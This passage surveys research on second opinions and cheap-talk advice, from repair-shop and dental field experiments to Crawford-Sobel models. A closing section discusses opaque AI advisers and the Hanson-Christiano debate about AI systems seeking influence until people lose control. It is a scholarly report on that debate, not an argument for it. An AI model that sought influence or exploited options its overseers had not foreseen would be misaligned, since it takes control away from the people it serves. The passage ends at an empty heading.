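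Clients can also do their own research. Prasad, Liu and Agarwal (2019), in *Personal research, second opinions, and the diagnostic effort of experts*, compared this with getting a second opinion in experiments with 244 participants. Experts could work hard on a diagnosis or make little effort, and clients couldn't see which. Experts worked harder and markets were more efficient when clients could research their problem before the consultation than when they could get a second opinion after it. Clients also preferred doing their own research. One possible reason for these results is that a second expert can guess as easily as the first. Research outside a laboratory is less reliable, and the German shoppers who brought in a false online diagnosis paid double.

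### Telling a repair shop about an earlier opinion

For *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) sent seven students to 103 randomly chosen computer shops in four German cities. Each student brought a desktop computer that wouldn't start because the researchers had destroyed two memory modules with an electric igniter. The rest of the computer worked, and a competent technician should have found the fault within ten minutes. Some students only asked for a repair. Others said that another shop had already diagnosed a hardware problem, and half of these added, falsely, that the problem was irreparable.

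| What the student said about another shop | Shops | Successful repairs | Average price of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 | 76% | €189 |
| It had found a hardware problem | 34 | 68% | €212 |
| It had found an irreparable hardware problem | 34 | 79% | €242 |

The table leaves out two shops that only handled software. The differences in successful repairs are not statistically significant, but with so few shops the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. Shops charged about 20 percent more on average when students mentioned another opinion. When the diagnoses are tested separately, the price increase is significant only for the false one.

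Bindra and colleagues suggest that a shop may expect a customer on a second visit to accept whatever it recommends. It may also conclude that somebody who repeats a wrong diagnosis knows little about computers. Or the customer may have begun to think about buying a new computer. The existing one was worth about €750, so a bill of €242 might look like a bargain.

Bindra and colleagues think their result casts doubt on the laboratory evidence in favour of second opinions, but the two experiments tested different things. In theory, a mechanic is honest because he fears that the client will go to another mechanic next, but the German shops had reason to believe that they were the second shop the client had visited. The students also never compared two offers, which is how a second opinion usually saves a client money. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to mention an earlier opinion,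 but not a reason to avoid getting another.

A quarter of the shops could not fix the computer whatever the student said. Bindra and colleagues blame a lack of skill, since almost anyone in Germany can open a computer repair shop. A client who picks a second shop at random therefore has a fair chance of getting an incompetent one.

*Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017), the Swiss study of 180 dentists, came closer to testing whether fear of a later opinion restrains an adviser. During some visits, the patient, whose teeth were healthy, mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website that offered free advice and was waiting for a reply. Dentists then recommended needless treatment slightly less often, but the difference was not significant. The threat was weak, because the dentist couldn't know whether a reply would come or be any good. Overtreatment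 was significantly more common among dentists who could offer an early appointment, and so presumably had time to fill.

### Advisers who exaggerate more when a second opinion is available

A second opinion can also make the first adviser less honest. Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, showed this in online experiments in which a client estimated how many of the 900 dots on a grid were filled in. The client saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for an estimate within ten of the right answer.

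The first adviser knew the answer was 301, but earned $5 if the client's estimate was too high and $10 if it was too high by at least 100. A second adviser could study the whole grid but did not know the answer, and earned $5 if the client's estimate was accurate. Clients knew how both advisers were paid.

In the first experiment, which had 146 first advisers, those who knew about a second adviser exaggerated by 173 dots on average. Those who had no second adviser, or didn't know about one, exaggerated by 105. Three more experiments varied the conditions:

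| Experiment | What the first adviser knew | Average exaggeration | Accurate clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No second adviser | 112 | 22% |
| 2 | Client can buy a second opinion for $2 | 173 | 40% |
| 2 | Client will get a free second opinion | 183 | 44% |
| 3 | Second adviser knows the answer and costs $0.50 | 70 | 80% |
| 3 | Second adviser knows the answer and costs $3 | 115 | 46% |
| 3 | Second adviser sees the grid for ten seconds and costs $0.50 | 142 | 16% |
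| 3 | Second adviser sees the grid for ten seconds and costs $3 | 157 | 9% |
| 4 | One round, no second adviser | 46 | 23% |
| 4 | One round, with a second adviser | 70 | 47% |
| 4 | Possibly more rounds, no second adviser | 37 | 21% |
| 4 | Possibly more rounds, with a second adviser | 31 | 36% |

Clients in the second experiment still estimated better when they could get a second opinion, because they gave it more weight than the first. When a second opinion cost $2, 71 percent of clients bought one, but this did not protect the other 29 percent. They received advice just as exaggerated as the buyers received, and much more exaggerated than when no second adviser existed. Only 20 percent of them estimated accurately, about the same share as among clients who could not get a second opinion. Sah and Loewenstein conclude that the worst situation may be one where second opinions are available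 but nobody uses them.

The usual calculation explains why advisers weren't disciplined even though so many clients checked. In the first three experiments, an adviser whose client gave the exact answer earned nothing, so *L* was zero, as it was for the bank. But the calculation doesn't explain why second opinions made matters worse. When clients had no second adviser, about half the advisers were roughly honest at their own expense, and some of that goodwill disappeared when clients could ask somebody else.

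Sah and Loewenstein think that a second opinion gives advisers an excuse to exaggerate. An adviser may feel less generous towards a client who shows distrust, or may start to see the relationship as purely commercial. Advisers who knew that the client would get a free second opinion admitted to caring more about their own pay and rated exaggeration as less unethical. But they answered after giving their advice, so they may have been justifying what they had done. Advisers whose clients could choose whether to consult a second adviser exaggerated about as much, but did not rate exaggeration as less unethical.

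The third experiment is evidence against another explanation, that advisers exaggerate because they expect the client to discount what they say, as a seller might ask for more before haggling. The first adviser exaggerated most when the second opinion was poor and expensive, which is when the adviser had least reason to worry about its influence.

In the same experiment, advisers exaggerated least when the second adviser knew the answer and cost only 50 cents. Sah and Loewenstein attribute this to the shame of exposure. But these advisers also had less to gain from exaggerating, since most clients would learn the right answer anyway. Their average of 70 dots was well below the 112 and 120 for advisers working alone in the first two experiments. The third experiment had no advisers working alone, so this is only a rough sign that advisers are more honest when clients can get a good, cheap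 second opinion than when they can't.

In the fourth experiment, the 632 first advisers no longer knew the exact answer. They now earned $5 if the client's estimate was accurate and $8 if it was at least 100 too high. Some also learned that there might be more rounds, and that the client could switch to another adviser after each one. A second opinion again increased exaggeration when there was only one round, but made no significant difference when there might be more.

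The prospect of more rounds significantly reduced exaggeration only among advisers whose clients had a second adviser. That makes sense if clients need something to compare the advice with before they can decide to leave. The evidence for this combined effect is weaker than for the other effects (p = 0.07).

### When a second doctor disagrees

Many health insurers have required patients to get a second opinion before major surgery. Sarvary's *Temporal Differentiation and the Market for Second Opinions* reproduces figures that *Business Week* reported in 1985 from one such programme, at the American company Owens-Illinois. Second doctors opposed 76 of 435 proposed operations, or 17 percent. They opposed 11 of 29 back operations and 16 of 58 knee operations, but only 3 of 52 cataract operations and 2 of 39 hernia repairs.

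Second doctors opposed 17 percent of the operations, but this does not show that 17 percent were unnecessary. Suppose that 47 of the 435 were unnecessary, and that second doctors opposed 80 percent of these but also, by mistake, 10 percent of the necessary ones. They would then have opposed about 38 unnecessary operations and 39 necessary ones, almost exactly the number they did oppose. About half of their objections would have been wrong, and they would have failed to oppose 9 unnecessary operations. The high figure for back surgery could likewise mean that surgeons proposed too much of it, or that honest doctors often disagree about back problems.

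MDLinx's *Do second opinions truly avert misdiagnosis?* describes a Mayo Clinic study in which James Naessens and colleagues compared patients' original diagnoses with their final ones. The diagnosis stayed the same in 12 percent of cases, became more precise in 66 percent, and presumably changed in the remaining fifth or so. People who seek a second opinion at a famous clinic probably have unusually difficult cases, so these figures don't apply to patients in general. They also don't establish that the final diagnosis was always right.

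In a study by Joann Elmore and colleagues, which Advisory Board (2022) summarises, knowing the first diagnosis swayed pathologists giving a second one, sometimes away from the correct answer. Elmore recommends hiding the first opinion if the purpose is to get an independent one. When two doctors agree, the patient learns much less if the second has followed the first.

### Operations that nobody proposes

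A mandatory second-opinion programme may also deter surgeons from proposing doubtful operations, because they expect somebody to review their recommendations. This is called the sentinel effect, and it is the form of discipline that could protect patients who never ask for another opinion.

Counting objections doesn't measure the sentinel effect. Suppose surgeons would have proposed 500 operations without a review but proposed only 435 because they expected one. The 65 operations they didn't propose would not be among the 76 that second doctors opposed. If the sentinel effect were strong enough, surgeons would propose hardly any doubtful operations, and the programme would record very few objections, just as a useless programme would if its reviewers approved everything.

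To measure the sentinel effect, a researcher would have to compare how many operations surgeons propose with and without a review, because total surgery rates can also fall for other reasons. Sah and Loewenstein cite a 1982 study by Suzanne Martin and colleagues as evidence that second opinions reduce unnecessary surgery. The study looked at surgery rates under a mandatory second-opinion programme for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Under such a programme, surgeons may propose fewer operations, second doctors may object, or patients may give up on an operation because they don't want to see another doctor. Only the first of these is the sentinel effect, and the operations surgeons stop proposing could include some that patients needed.

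### A campaign against needless hysterectomies

From February to October 1984, newspapers in the Swiss canton of Ticino ran a campaign asking whether local surgeons were performing too many hysterectomies, and one daily advised women to seek a second opinion. In 1982, the canton's hysterectomy rate had been almost double that of the West Midlands in England. Within the canton, the operation was more common in areas with more gynaecologists and surgical beds, which suggests that some women had it because surgeons and beds were available.

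Colombo and Ursino describe the results, which Domenighetti and colleagues published in 1988. From the start of the campaign through the following year, the annual rate of hysterectomies in Ticino fell by 25.8 percent. In the canton of Bern, which had no campaign, the rate rose by 1 percent.

The Ticino campaign made patients across a whole canton warier at once, unlike the taxi experiments in Athens, and a gynaecologist could not easily tell which patients had read the newspapers. Domenighetti and colleagues believe that the publicity made doctors more careful, but women may also have refused operations or followed press advice about second opinions. Because the study compared only two cantons, some other local change could also explain part of the fall, and some of the missing operations may have been necessary.

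Colombo and Ursino interpret the campaign with a model in which some doctors are always honest and the rest overtreat when they expect to get away with it. Patients' beliefs about the share of honest doctors may be wrong. The second doctor sometimes finds out that the patient has already seen another doctor.

Take the extreme case where the second doctor always knows. Suppose half of all patients need an expensive treatment, which costs them 4 more than the simple one, and a second opinion costs 0.6. A dishonest second doctor has nothing to fear and always recommends the expensive treatment, so a second opinion is useful only if the first doctor may be dishonest and the second may be honest. Solving this case gives the following results:

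| Share of doctors that patients believe are honest | How often dishonest first doctors overtreat a minor problem |
|---|---|
| 30% | 100% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 70% | 91% |
| 80% | 100% |

Patients who think 80 percent of doctors are honest don't bother with a second opinion, and those who think only 30 percent are honest expect the second doctor to be no better. News that lowers patients' estimate from 80 to 60 percent makes dishonest doctors behave a little better, but a further drop to 30 percent makes them behave worse, even if the news behind it is true. If second doctors never know about the first visit and overtreatment isn't too profitable, greater suspicion no longer makes doctors behave worse, and they are most honest when patients believe that no doctors are honest.

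On this interpretation, women in Ticino had trusted their doctors too much, and the campaign made them suspicious enough to ask questions. But the model also allows for a rise in hysterectomies, so the fall doesn't confirm it. To match the laboratory data from Mimra and colleagues, Colombo and Ursino have to assume that participants believed 91 percent of doctors were honest, when by their own estimate only 42 percent were.

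### When a second opinion is worth getting

The evidence suggests that second opinions work best when the second adviser is competent and easy to consult, and the first expects to lose business for giving bad advice.

Competence and easy access tend to conflict. Sarvary notes that some highly regarded doctors specialise in second opinions and charge significantly more for them than a first diagnosis usually costs. A poor second opinion at a high price can be worse than none. In the third dot experiment, clients who paid $3 to consult somebody who had seen the grid for ten seconds ended up with $0.50 on average, while those who kept their money ended up with $3.43. Clients who paid $0.50 to consult somebody who knew the answer ended up with $4.66, while those who didn't pay ended up with $2.17. An insurer that chooses the second doctor and pays the bill can give patients both competence and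 easy access.

Trust, as well as price, can keep people from asking for a second opinion. Clients in the dot experiments were less likely to buy one if they trusted the first adviser, but their trust had little to do with how good the advice was. Sah and Loewenstein also cite a 2011 study that found dental patients were more likely to receive needlessly expensive treatment from a dentist they had been seeing for a long time. Patients like these could benefit from a second opinion but may feel that asking for one would insult the dentist. Keeping it confidential would spare them the embarrassment and give the dentist no excuse to be less generous. It would also reduce the dentist's fear of exposure.

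Making second opinions easy to get is not enough to keep the first adviser honest, as the laboratory doctors' behavior showed when second opinions became cheaper. Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* finds that, in a model where advisers sell only advice, cheaper consultations can make each adviser less informative. A surgeon has a stronger reason for restraint if a second doctor's objection would lose him the operation. But if the insurer will pay regardless of the second opinion, and the patient usually goes ahead, the surgeon can propose the operation as freely as before.

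## Advisers who only talk

An adviser who sells nothing, unlike a surgeon, has no fee to lose if somebody else disagrees with him. When a town council asks its engineer how much to spend on a bridge, he can't prove that his figure is right, and the council can ignore it. Economists call such advice cheap talk because it costs nothing to give, nobody can verify it, and it binds nobody.

If the engineer always wants a grander bridge than the council does, the council has good reason to distrust him, but it can often still learn something from him. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed this in *Strategic Information Transmission*, the paper on which most later work builds.

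### How bias coarsens advice

Suppose the right sum for the bridge, *t*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the engineer knows it. If the council spends *a*, its loss is (*a* − *t*)². The engineer's loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so he always wants the council to spend *b* more than *t*. The council knows this bias, which is 10 in this example.

The engineer can't credibly name the exact sum, because if the council believed him, he would say 60 whenever the right sum was 50. But he can credibly say whether the sum is low or high, provided that "low" means 0 to 30 and "high" means 30 to 100. The council then spends the average of the range he names, which is 15 or 65. When the right sum is 20, the engineer wants 30. He says "low" and gets 15, because saying "high" would get him 65, which is further from 30. When the right sum is 40, he wants 50, which is closer to 65, so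 he says "high". When it is exactly 30, he wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so both answers suit him equally.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose two neighbouring ranges have lengths *m* and *n* and meet at *x*. The council spends *x* − *m*/2 after one report and *x* + *n*/2 after the other. An engineer who sees *x* wants *x* + *b*, and he is indifferent between the reports only if

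*n* = *m* + 4*b*.

Each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it, so advice is vaguest about the large sums the engineer likes to recommend. There can be *N* ranges only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 100. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the council's average loss.

| Engineer's bias | Most ranges he can distinguish | Typical error with his advice | Error if he decides himself |
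|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 12.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 | 10 |
| 25 | 1 | 28.9 | 25 |

If there is only one range, the engineer conveys nothing. Even an engineer with a small bias may convey nothing, because he has no reason to say anything meaningful if the council expects empty talk and ignores what he says.

The last column shows that the council would do better to let the engineer spend what he likes. He would overspend by 10 every time, but that does less harm than the errors caused by vague advice. The vagueness hurts the engineer too. Since the council spends the right amount on average after each report, he never gets the extra 10 he wants, and he also suffers from the errors. He would promise to tell the exact truth if he could make the council believe him.

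Aybas and Callander (2024) argue that a biased expert's talk need not lose so much information. The engineer hides the right sum because a council that learned it would know exactly how to undo his bias. In a complex environment, knowing that one option works reveals little about the others, so the council can't easily adjust his recommendation. He then has no need to deceive and can be precise without losing credibility.

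### Listeners who already know something

A council's knowledge of bridges changes what the engineer is willing to say, often for the worse, though it should also make the council harder to fool.

In *Expert advice for amateurs* (Lai, 2014), the listener knows only whether the truth lies above or below a certain point. Suppose the council knows whether the right sum is above or below 50. If the sum is 30 and the engineer says "high", an uninformed council spends 65, far more than the 40 he wants. The informed council knows that the sum is below 50, so it takes "high" to mean 30 to 50 and spends 40, exactly what he wants.

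The engineer therefore exaggerates more often. When the sum is below 50, the boundary between "low" and "high" has to fall from 30 to 5. The council still gains overall, as its typical error falls from 17.6 to 12.3, but its own knowledge would have brought the error down to 14.4 without any advice. The engineer's advice now reduces the error by only about 2, compared with 11.3 before.

Informed listeners can also make advice worse for uninformed ones. Suppose the engineer advises many councils, half of them know whether the sum is above 50, and he can't tell which ones know. The boundary then falls from 30 to about 22, and an uninformed council's typical error rises from 17.6 to 20.2. This happens because informed councils correct his exaggerations, which makes exaggerating safer for him. He also loses nothing when councils are informed, whereas the mechanic lost money when informed clients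 left, which protected his other clients.

In Lai's own model, the dividing point varies between listeners and the expert doesn't know it. Some listeners end up worse off than if they had known nothing, presumably those who learn very little from their dividing point. On average, though, listeners still benefit from the knowledge.

*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) gives an example in which the listener's knowledge does more harm than good. On the bridge's scale, the right sum is 0, 50 or 100, each equally likely, and the engineer wants 33 more than the council. He can credibly tell an uninformed council whether the right sum is 0. When it is, he wants the council to spend 33, so he would rather it spent nothing than the 75 it would spend if he lied.

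Suppose the council now has a consultant's report that is right 70 percent of the time and never mistakes 0 for 100 or the reverse. When the sum is 0 and the engineer denies it, the council will usually have a report of 0, so it concludes that the sum must be 50 and spends that. This is close enough to the 33 he wants to make the lie worthwhile. He can therefore no longer say anything credible, and the council has to rely on the report alone, which raises its typical error from 20 to 27.

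The council would do better to promise not to read the report, but it couldn't keep the promise, because once the engineer has spoken, reading the report can only help. Moreno de Barreda proves that when errors in the listener's information are symmetric around the truth, sufficiently precise information ends all communication from the expert, however small the expert's bias.

A principal's knowledge does the most harm when it is almost as good as the adviser's. *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2009) studies a choice between two actions. Suppose a manager must decide whether to launch a product that is as likely to succeed as to fail. The right decision is worth 1 to her and 1 to her analyst, but she gets an extra 0.2 from launching and he gets an extra 0.2 from not launching. She therefore wants to launch if the chance of success is above 40 percent, and he wants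 to launch only if it is above 60 percent. His evidence is right 80 percent of the time.

If the manager has no evidence of her own, the analyst tells the truth, because his evidence puts the chance of success at 80 or 20 percent and they agree on what to do in both cases. But suppose she has evidence that is right 75 percent of the time. If hers is favourable, she launches whatever he says, so his report matters only when hers is unfavourable. If his is favourable and hers isn't, the chance of success is 57 percent, and she would launch but he wouldn't. He therefore hides his favourable evidence. With these numbers, he stops reporting honestly once her evidence is right more than 73 percent of the time. As her evidence approaches his in quality, conflicting evidence leaves the odds close to even, and the slightest bias is enough to decide what he says. This extreme result depends on the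 manager having only two options. If she could choose any size of launch, he could still be honest if his bias were small enough.

The listener's knowledge can also have the opposite effect. Ishida and Shimizu (2012), in *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?*, consider a listener whose source is either exactly right or nonsense, and who doesn't know which. Suppose the council's source is exactly right half the time, the right sum is 30, and the source gives 30. If the engineer says "low", the source's figure fits his report, so the council trusts it more and spends about 27 instead of 15, which he prefers. If he says "high", the council decides that its source must be nonsense and spends 65. Lying therefore leaves him no better or worse off than if the council knew nothing, while honesty gets him a better result. The boundary can therefore rise from 30 to 36. An engineer with a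 bias of 25 can also give this council some information, though he could give none to an uninformed council.

So a listener's knowledge makes an adviser less honest when she uses it to correct his lies, and more honest when his lies make her disregard it. Most people's knowledge probably has the first effect, since it is more often roughly right than perfect or worthless.

A listener might also tell the adviser what she knows before he speaks. Chiba and Hori (2020), in *Two-sided Strategic Information Transmission*, model this extra step and find that such messages can be informative. But in a model in Lai's *Essays on Strategic Information Transmission* (2009), the expert becomes annoyed and less helpful when he feels that a knowledgeable listener is challenging his authority, so she may choose to keep quiet. The laboratory advisers who exaggerated more when their clients could consult someone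 else may have been similarly annoyed.

### One statement for two audiences

So far the engineer has spoken only to the council. If he publishes his advice, he must also consider how other people will react to it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses an adviser who knows which of two states is true and speaks to two listeners, separately or together. Each listener wants to match her action to the state.

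Let *v* be what the adviser gains when the first listener acts on the truth instead of a falsehood, and *w* the same for the second. Either can be negative, and both can depend on the state. In private, he can be truthful with a listener only if he doesn't lose by it in either state. In public, he has to say the same thing to both, so what matters is the total:

*v* + *w* ≥ 0 in both states.

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested this in a laboratory, where the state was heads or tails. Three of their cases gave the adviser these gains from the truth, in points:

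| Case | First listener | Second listener | Total | Can he be truthful in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided discipline | +25 | −15 | +10 | Yes |
| Subversion | +10 | −15 | −5 | No |
| Mutual discipline, heads | −10 | +20 | +10 | Yes |
| Mutual discipline, tails | +20 | −10 | +10 | Yes |

In one-sided discipline, an adviser who would mislead one listener in private tells her the truth in public because he cares more about informing the other listener. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants investors to know its prospects but would like to scare off a rival. If investors matter more to the firm, the rival can learn from its public statements. If the rival matters more, investors can't believe the firm's public statements, though they could have believed private ones, a result called subversion. Similarly, letters of recommendation are confidential because a referee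 may be less honest if the candidate will read the letter.

In mutual discipline, neither listener could trust the adviser in private. For example, a firm always wants its creditors to think that profits are high and its union to think that they are low. These aims conflict when both are listening, so the firm may then have to tell the truth.

With many listeners, one-sided discipline works like the mechanic's threshold, except that the listeners the adviser wants to inform take the place of the informed clients. These listeners don't have to recognise a lie or know anything.

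With two states, an adviser who would be truthful with each listener in private will also be truthful in public. This is not always true with more states. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found cases with three kinds of adviser in which the adviser can convey information in private but not in public.

An adviser may also prefer silence even when the truth would be believed. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom will stay as long as she has a reasonable chance of getting it. If the boss announces who will get it, the other one leaves, so he keeps both by saying nothing. The candidates would rather know, since a listener in this model is never worse off for learning the truth.

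In Battaglini and Makarov's experiment, 48 students played 18 rounds with one listener and then 20 with two. An adviser whose messages were uninformative would be truthful half the time, and the action of a listener who ignored him would match his message half the time.

| Case | Truthful to first listener in private | Truthful to second in private | Truthful in public | First listener acted on public message | Second listener acted on public message |
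|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided discipline | 96% | 72% | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% | 95% | 92% |

The advisers responded to the second listener as the theory predicts, although under subversion they were more truthful than predicted. The listeners did less well. Under one-sided discipline, the second listener could have trusted almost everything she heard, but she acted against it 83 percent of the time and chose wrongly in at least three-quarters of cases. She seems to have noticed that the adviser gained from her mistakes but overlooked the other listener, who kept him honest. A listener benefits from this discipline only if she realises that it exists. The listeners' errors tended to disappear with practice, but such errors may be harder to correct outside a laboratory, where listeners rarely know what an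 adviser stands to gain from other people.

### Several advisers

If the council can also ask somebody else, the engineer is in much the same position as when the council has knowledge of its own, and he may say less. Moreno de Barreda cites a 1993 model by David Austen-Smith in which two committees advise a legislature. Each committee reveals less than it would as the only adviser, but together they reveal more than one would alone. Consulting an extra adviser need not hurt the listener, because she can ignore him, whereas she can't ignore what she knows herself.

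How much another adviser helps depends on what he wants. Suppose the engineer still wants 10 more than the council, while the treasurer wants 10 less. The council asks the engineer whether the right sum is above 20 and the treasurer whether it is below 80, then spends 10, 50 or 90 depending on their answers. If the right sum is 20, the engineer wants 30, which is halfway between 10 and 50, so he has no reason to lie about which side of 20 the sum is on. If it is 80, the treasurer wants 70, which is halfway between 50 and 90, so he has no reason to lie either. The typical error is 13.9, compared with 17.6 when the council asks only the engineer.

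Replacing the treasurer with a builder who wants 20 more than the council wouldn't help in this way. Whichever adviser draws a boundary, the range above it must be at least 40 longer than the range below, which leaves no room for a third range. Krishna and Morgan, in *A Model of Expertise*, prove the corresponding general results for two perfectly informed experts who speak in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, the listener can do no better than ignore the more biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a longer debate in which they can answer each other may reveal the whole truth.

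### Questions an adviser has no reason to distort

In 2002, Battaglini showed that two biased advisers can reveal everything they know when the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose the council must decide how much to spend on a bridge and on a school. The engineer wants to spend 10 more than the council on the bridge but agrees with it about the school, and the head teacher wants to spend 10 more on the school but agrees about the bridge. If both advisers know the right sum for each project, the council can learn both sums by asking the engineer about the school and the head teacher about the bridge. Each adviser then influences only the spending on which he agrees with the council, so he has no reason to lie.

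The method doesn't require such a neat division of interests. An engineer who wanted 10 more for both projects would still agree with the council about the difference between the two sums, so the council could ask him about that. The size of the biases doesn't matter either. But the two advisers' biases must not lie along the same line, or both advisers will want to distort the same thing.

It is less promising in practice because the head teacher has to know what the bridge should cost, and most head teachers don't. The two decisions must also be separate. If the town can spend only 100 in total, a cheaper school leaves more for the bridge, so the engineer will play down what the school needs. And if towns that need a large bridge usually need a large school too, and the head teacher's estimate of the bridge is poor, the council will treat the engineer's answer about the school as a clue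 to the cost of the bridge. The engineer then has a reason to exaggerate what the school needs.

### Keeping advisers apart

Krishna and Morgan's pessimistic conclusion about experts with similar biases depends on the second expert hearing what the first has said. Suppose instead that the council questions the engineer and the builder separately and believes the lower of their figures. If the right sum is 50 and the builder says so, the engineer gains nothing by saying 60, because the council will still spend 50. The same is true of the builder, so both can tell the exact truth even though both want the council to spend more.

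This no longer works if the builder hears the engineer first. The engineer says 60, and the builder, who would like 70, repeats it. They could also agree on 60 beforehand. If honest mistakes make the advisers' estimates differ a little, each has a reason to raise his figure slightly, because he knows it counts only if it is the lower one. Keeping advisers apart is therefore useful, but it isn't enough to make them truthful.

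Secrecy can also make advisers work harder. In *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information* (Shen 2025), a principal consults advisers who must pay to investigate, then hires one to carry out what he recommended. These advisers have a stake in the decision because they want the job, but the principal faces the same question of what to tell each of them. She does best to approach them one at a time, reveal nothing about earlier answers, and hire someone as soon as the remaining advisers couldn't change her mind. Each adviser then thinks he may be among the first and has a good chance of being hired if he is right, which makes investigating worthwhile.

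Shen's principal also has information of her own. If she overrates it, advisers may recommend what they think she already believes instead of what they found. In some cases, no procedure can then get the best decision out of them, even if investigating costs almost nothing. Shen finds that consulting enough advisers solves the problem, because each then has less to gain by standing out from the others.

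### Sending somebody else to ask

If advisers adjust their advice to what the listener believes, she may gain by sending someone with different beliefs in her place. Sanyal and Sengupta (2005), in *Reputation, Cheap Talk and Delegation*, work out when this happens. In one of their examples, villagers who share the cost and benefit of a well disagree about whether there is water underground. They can ask a hydrologist, but some hydrologists are quacks who know nothing. All hydrologists want to be hired again.

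Suppose the village gains 100 if it drills and finds water and loses 100 if the well is dry. Half of hydrologists are competent, and their findings are right 80 percent of the time. The other half are quacks. A villager who thinks the chance of water is 60 percent would drill without advice and expect to gain 20. If she consults a hydrologist, she expects a competent one to recommend drilling 56 percent of the time, so a quack tries to pass for competent by recommending it equally often. She follows the advice and expects to gain 25.6.

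When the hydrologist is a quack, she would rather he recommended drilling, since she would drill without advice. She can make that more likely by sending a neighbour who is keener on drilling than she is. If the neighbour thinks the chance of water is two in three, a quack recommends drilling 60 percent of the time, and by her own reckoning the expected gain rises to 26. A neighbour who was any keener would drill whatever the hydrologist said, and the expected gain would fall back to 20. She therefore does best to send the keenest neighbour who would still follow the hydrologist's advice. Someone who leans against drilling should likewise send a more sceptical neighbour.

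The improvement from 25.6 to 26 is small, and it depends on everyone knowing what everyone else believes and on nobody finding out whether there was water if the village doesn't drill. Sanyal and Sengupta show that if the truth came out whether or not the village drilled, the hydrologist's advice would be useless to everyone. But hiding the truth in more cases can encourage less well-informed experts to recommend projects more often. This happens in *When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2011), where the principal can abandon a project after bad news partway through and then never learns whether it would have worked.

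A principal can also look for an adviser whose beliefs differ from her own. In *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik 2009), the adviser wants the same outcome as the principal but expects the evidence to support a different conclusion. Investigating takes effort on his part, and he can hide what he finds but can't falsify it, so this is not cheap talk. An adviser who disagrees with her investigates harder, because he expects the evidence to persuade her and because she will suspect him of hiding something if he reports nothing. He also hides more of the evidence that goes against him. When the disagreement is slight, he hides very little but still works appreciably harder, so the principal should choose an adviser who disagrees with her a little over one who doesn't disagree at all.

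That also weakens the case for letting the engineer decide how much to spend. Delegation looked attractive when he already knew the right sum. But if he has to investigate first, he may not bother when he controls the spending, because he has nobody to persuade.

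## AI advisers whose objectives and conduct cannot be inspected

The town council knew less about bridges than its engineer did, but it knew which way he was biased and what he could recommend. People who ask an AI system for advice may know neither. The system's objective comes from training and from instructions they usually can't see, and they can't watch how it treats anyone else. It is an opaque adviser, meaning one whose objective, reasoning or conduct towards others nobody can inspect. Such a system may eventually also be more capable than everyone it advises, and people disagree about whether the economic theory of principals and agents would still apply to it then.

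### Whether a cleverer agent is a worse one

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the theory applies and is fairly reassuring. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that increasingly capable AI systems will pursue goals that are easy to measure, or seek influence for its own sake, until people lose control of their society. On Hanson's reading, Christiano expects agency losses to grow so much faster than the benefits of AI that people end up far worse off than before.

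Hanson finds it more plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Suppose an adviser could make a client 100 better off, but the client loses 20 of that because their interests differ. If a more capable adviser could make the client 200 better off, the loss might rise to 40, and the client would keep 160 instead of 80. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when results are noisy and when agents can hide more, are hard to replace or can coordinate. They have not found that cleverer agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume agents who never make reasoning mistakes, yet the losses are typically modest. Hanson also imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and doubts that the child would do better with less capable ones.

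His critics answer that the principals in these models never make reasoning mistakes either. They lack particular facts, such as which part of the car is broken, but they can work out what a selfish agent would do with those facts. That is how the mechanic's clients could tell from his prices whether he would gain by lying. Critics searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and asked several contract theorists for examples, but found only two papers.

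They also argue that a small change in the assumptions can reverse results in this field. This happened in the models of second opinions and of informed listeners, so a modest loss in a model of mechanics is weak evidence that the loss would be modest with a very different adviser.

The critics' most important objection is that nearly all the models assume the principal knows everything the agent could do. A car owner, for example, knows that the mechanic can fit a gasket or a cooler. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it does so with a catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. We can't use a model that assumes people know about the catalyst in advance to estimate how likely such a surprise is.

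Hanson replies that real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, so economists would have had good reason to model this unawareness if models without it had failed to explain many real agency problems. He adds that one can accuse any theory of depending on unproven assumptions. The critics say that some economists have written models with unaware principals, but that little can be learned from them, because the harm follows directly from assuming that the agent has a harmful option the principal hasn't thought of and gains by using it. Hanson doesn't see this simplicity as a fault, since the theory of supply and demand is also simple but useful.

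Hanson is right that anyone who predicts catastrophic losses bears the burden of argument. The critics don't claim to have met it, and conclude only that existing models can't settle the matter. But Hanson's example of a young monarch with a clever minister is less reassuring than he suggests. Such a monarch is usually surrounded by other adults who are about as clever as the minister, can tell when he is lying, and would like his job, whereas the dispute is about what happens when there are no such adults.

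Christiano has also said that his scenario doesn't need unusually large agency losses. AI systems could grow rich from ordinary ones, and the harm would come later, from how they used their wealth. Models of agency measure how much an agent can extract from a task, but not how the agent uses those gains.

### What happens to the threshold

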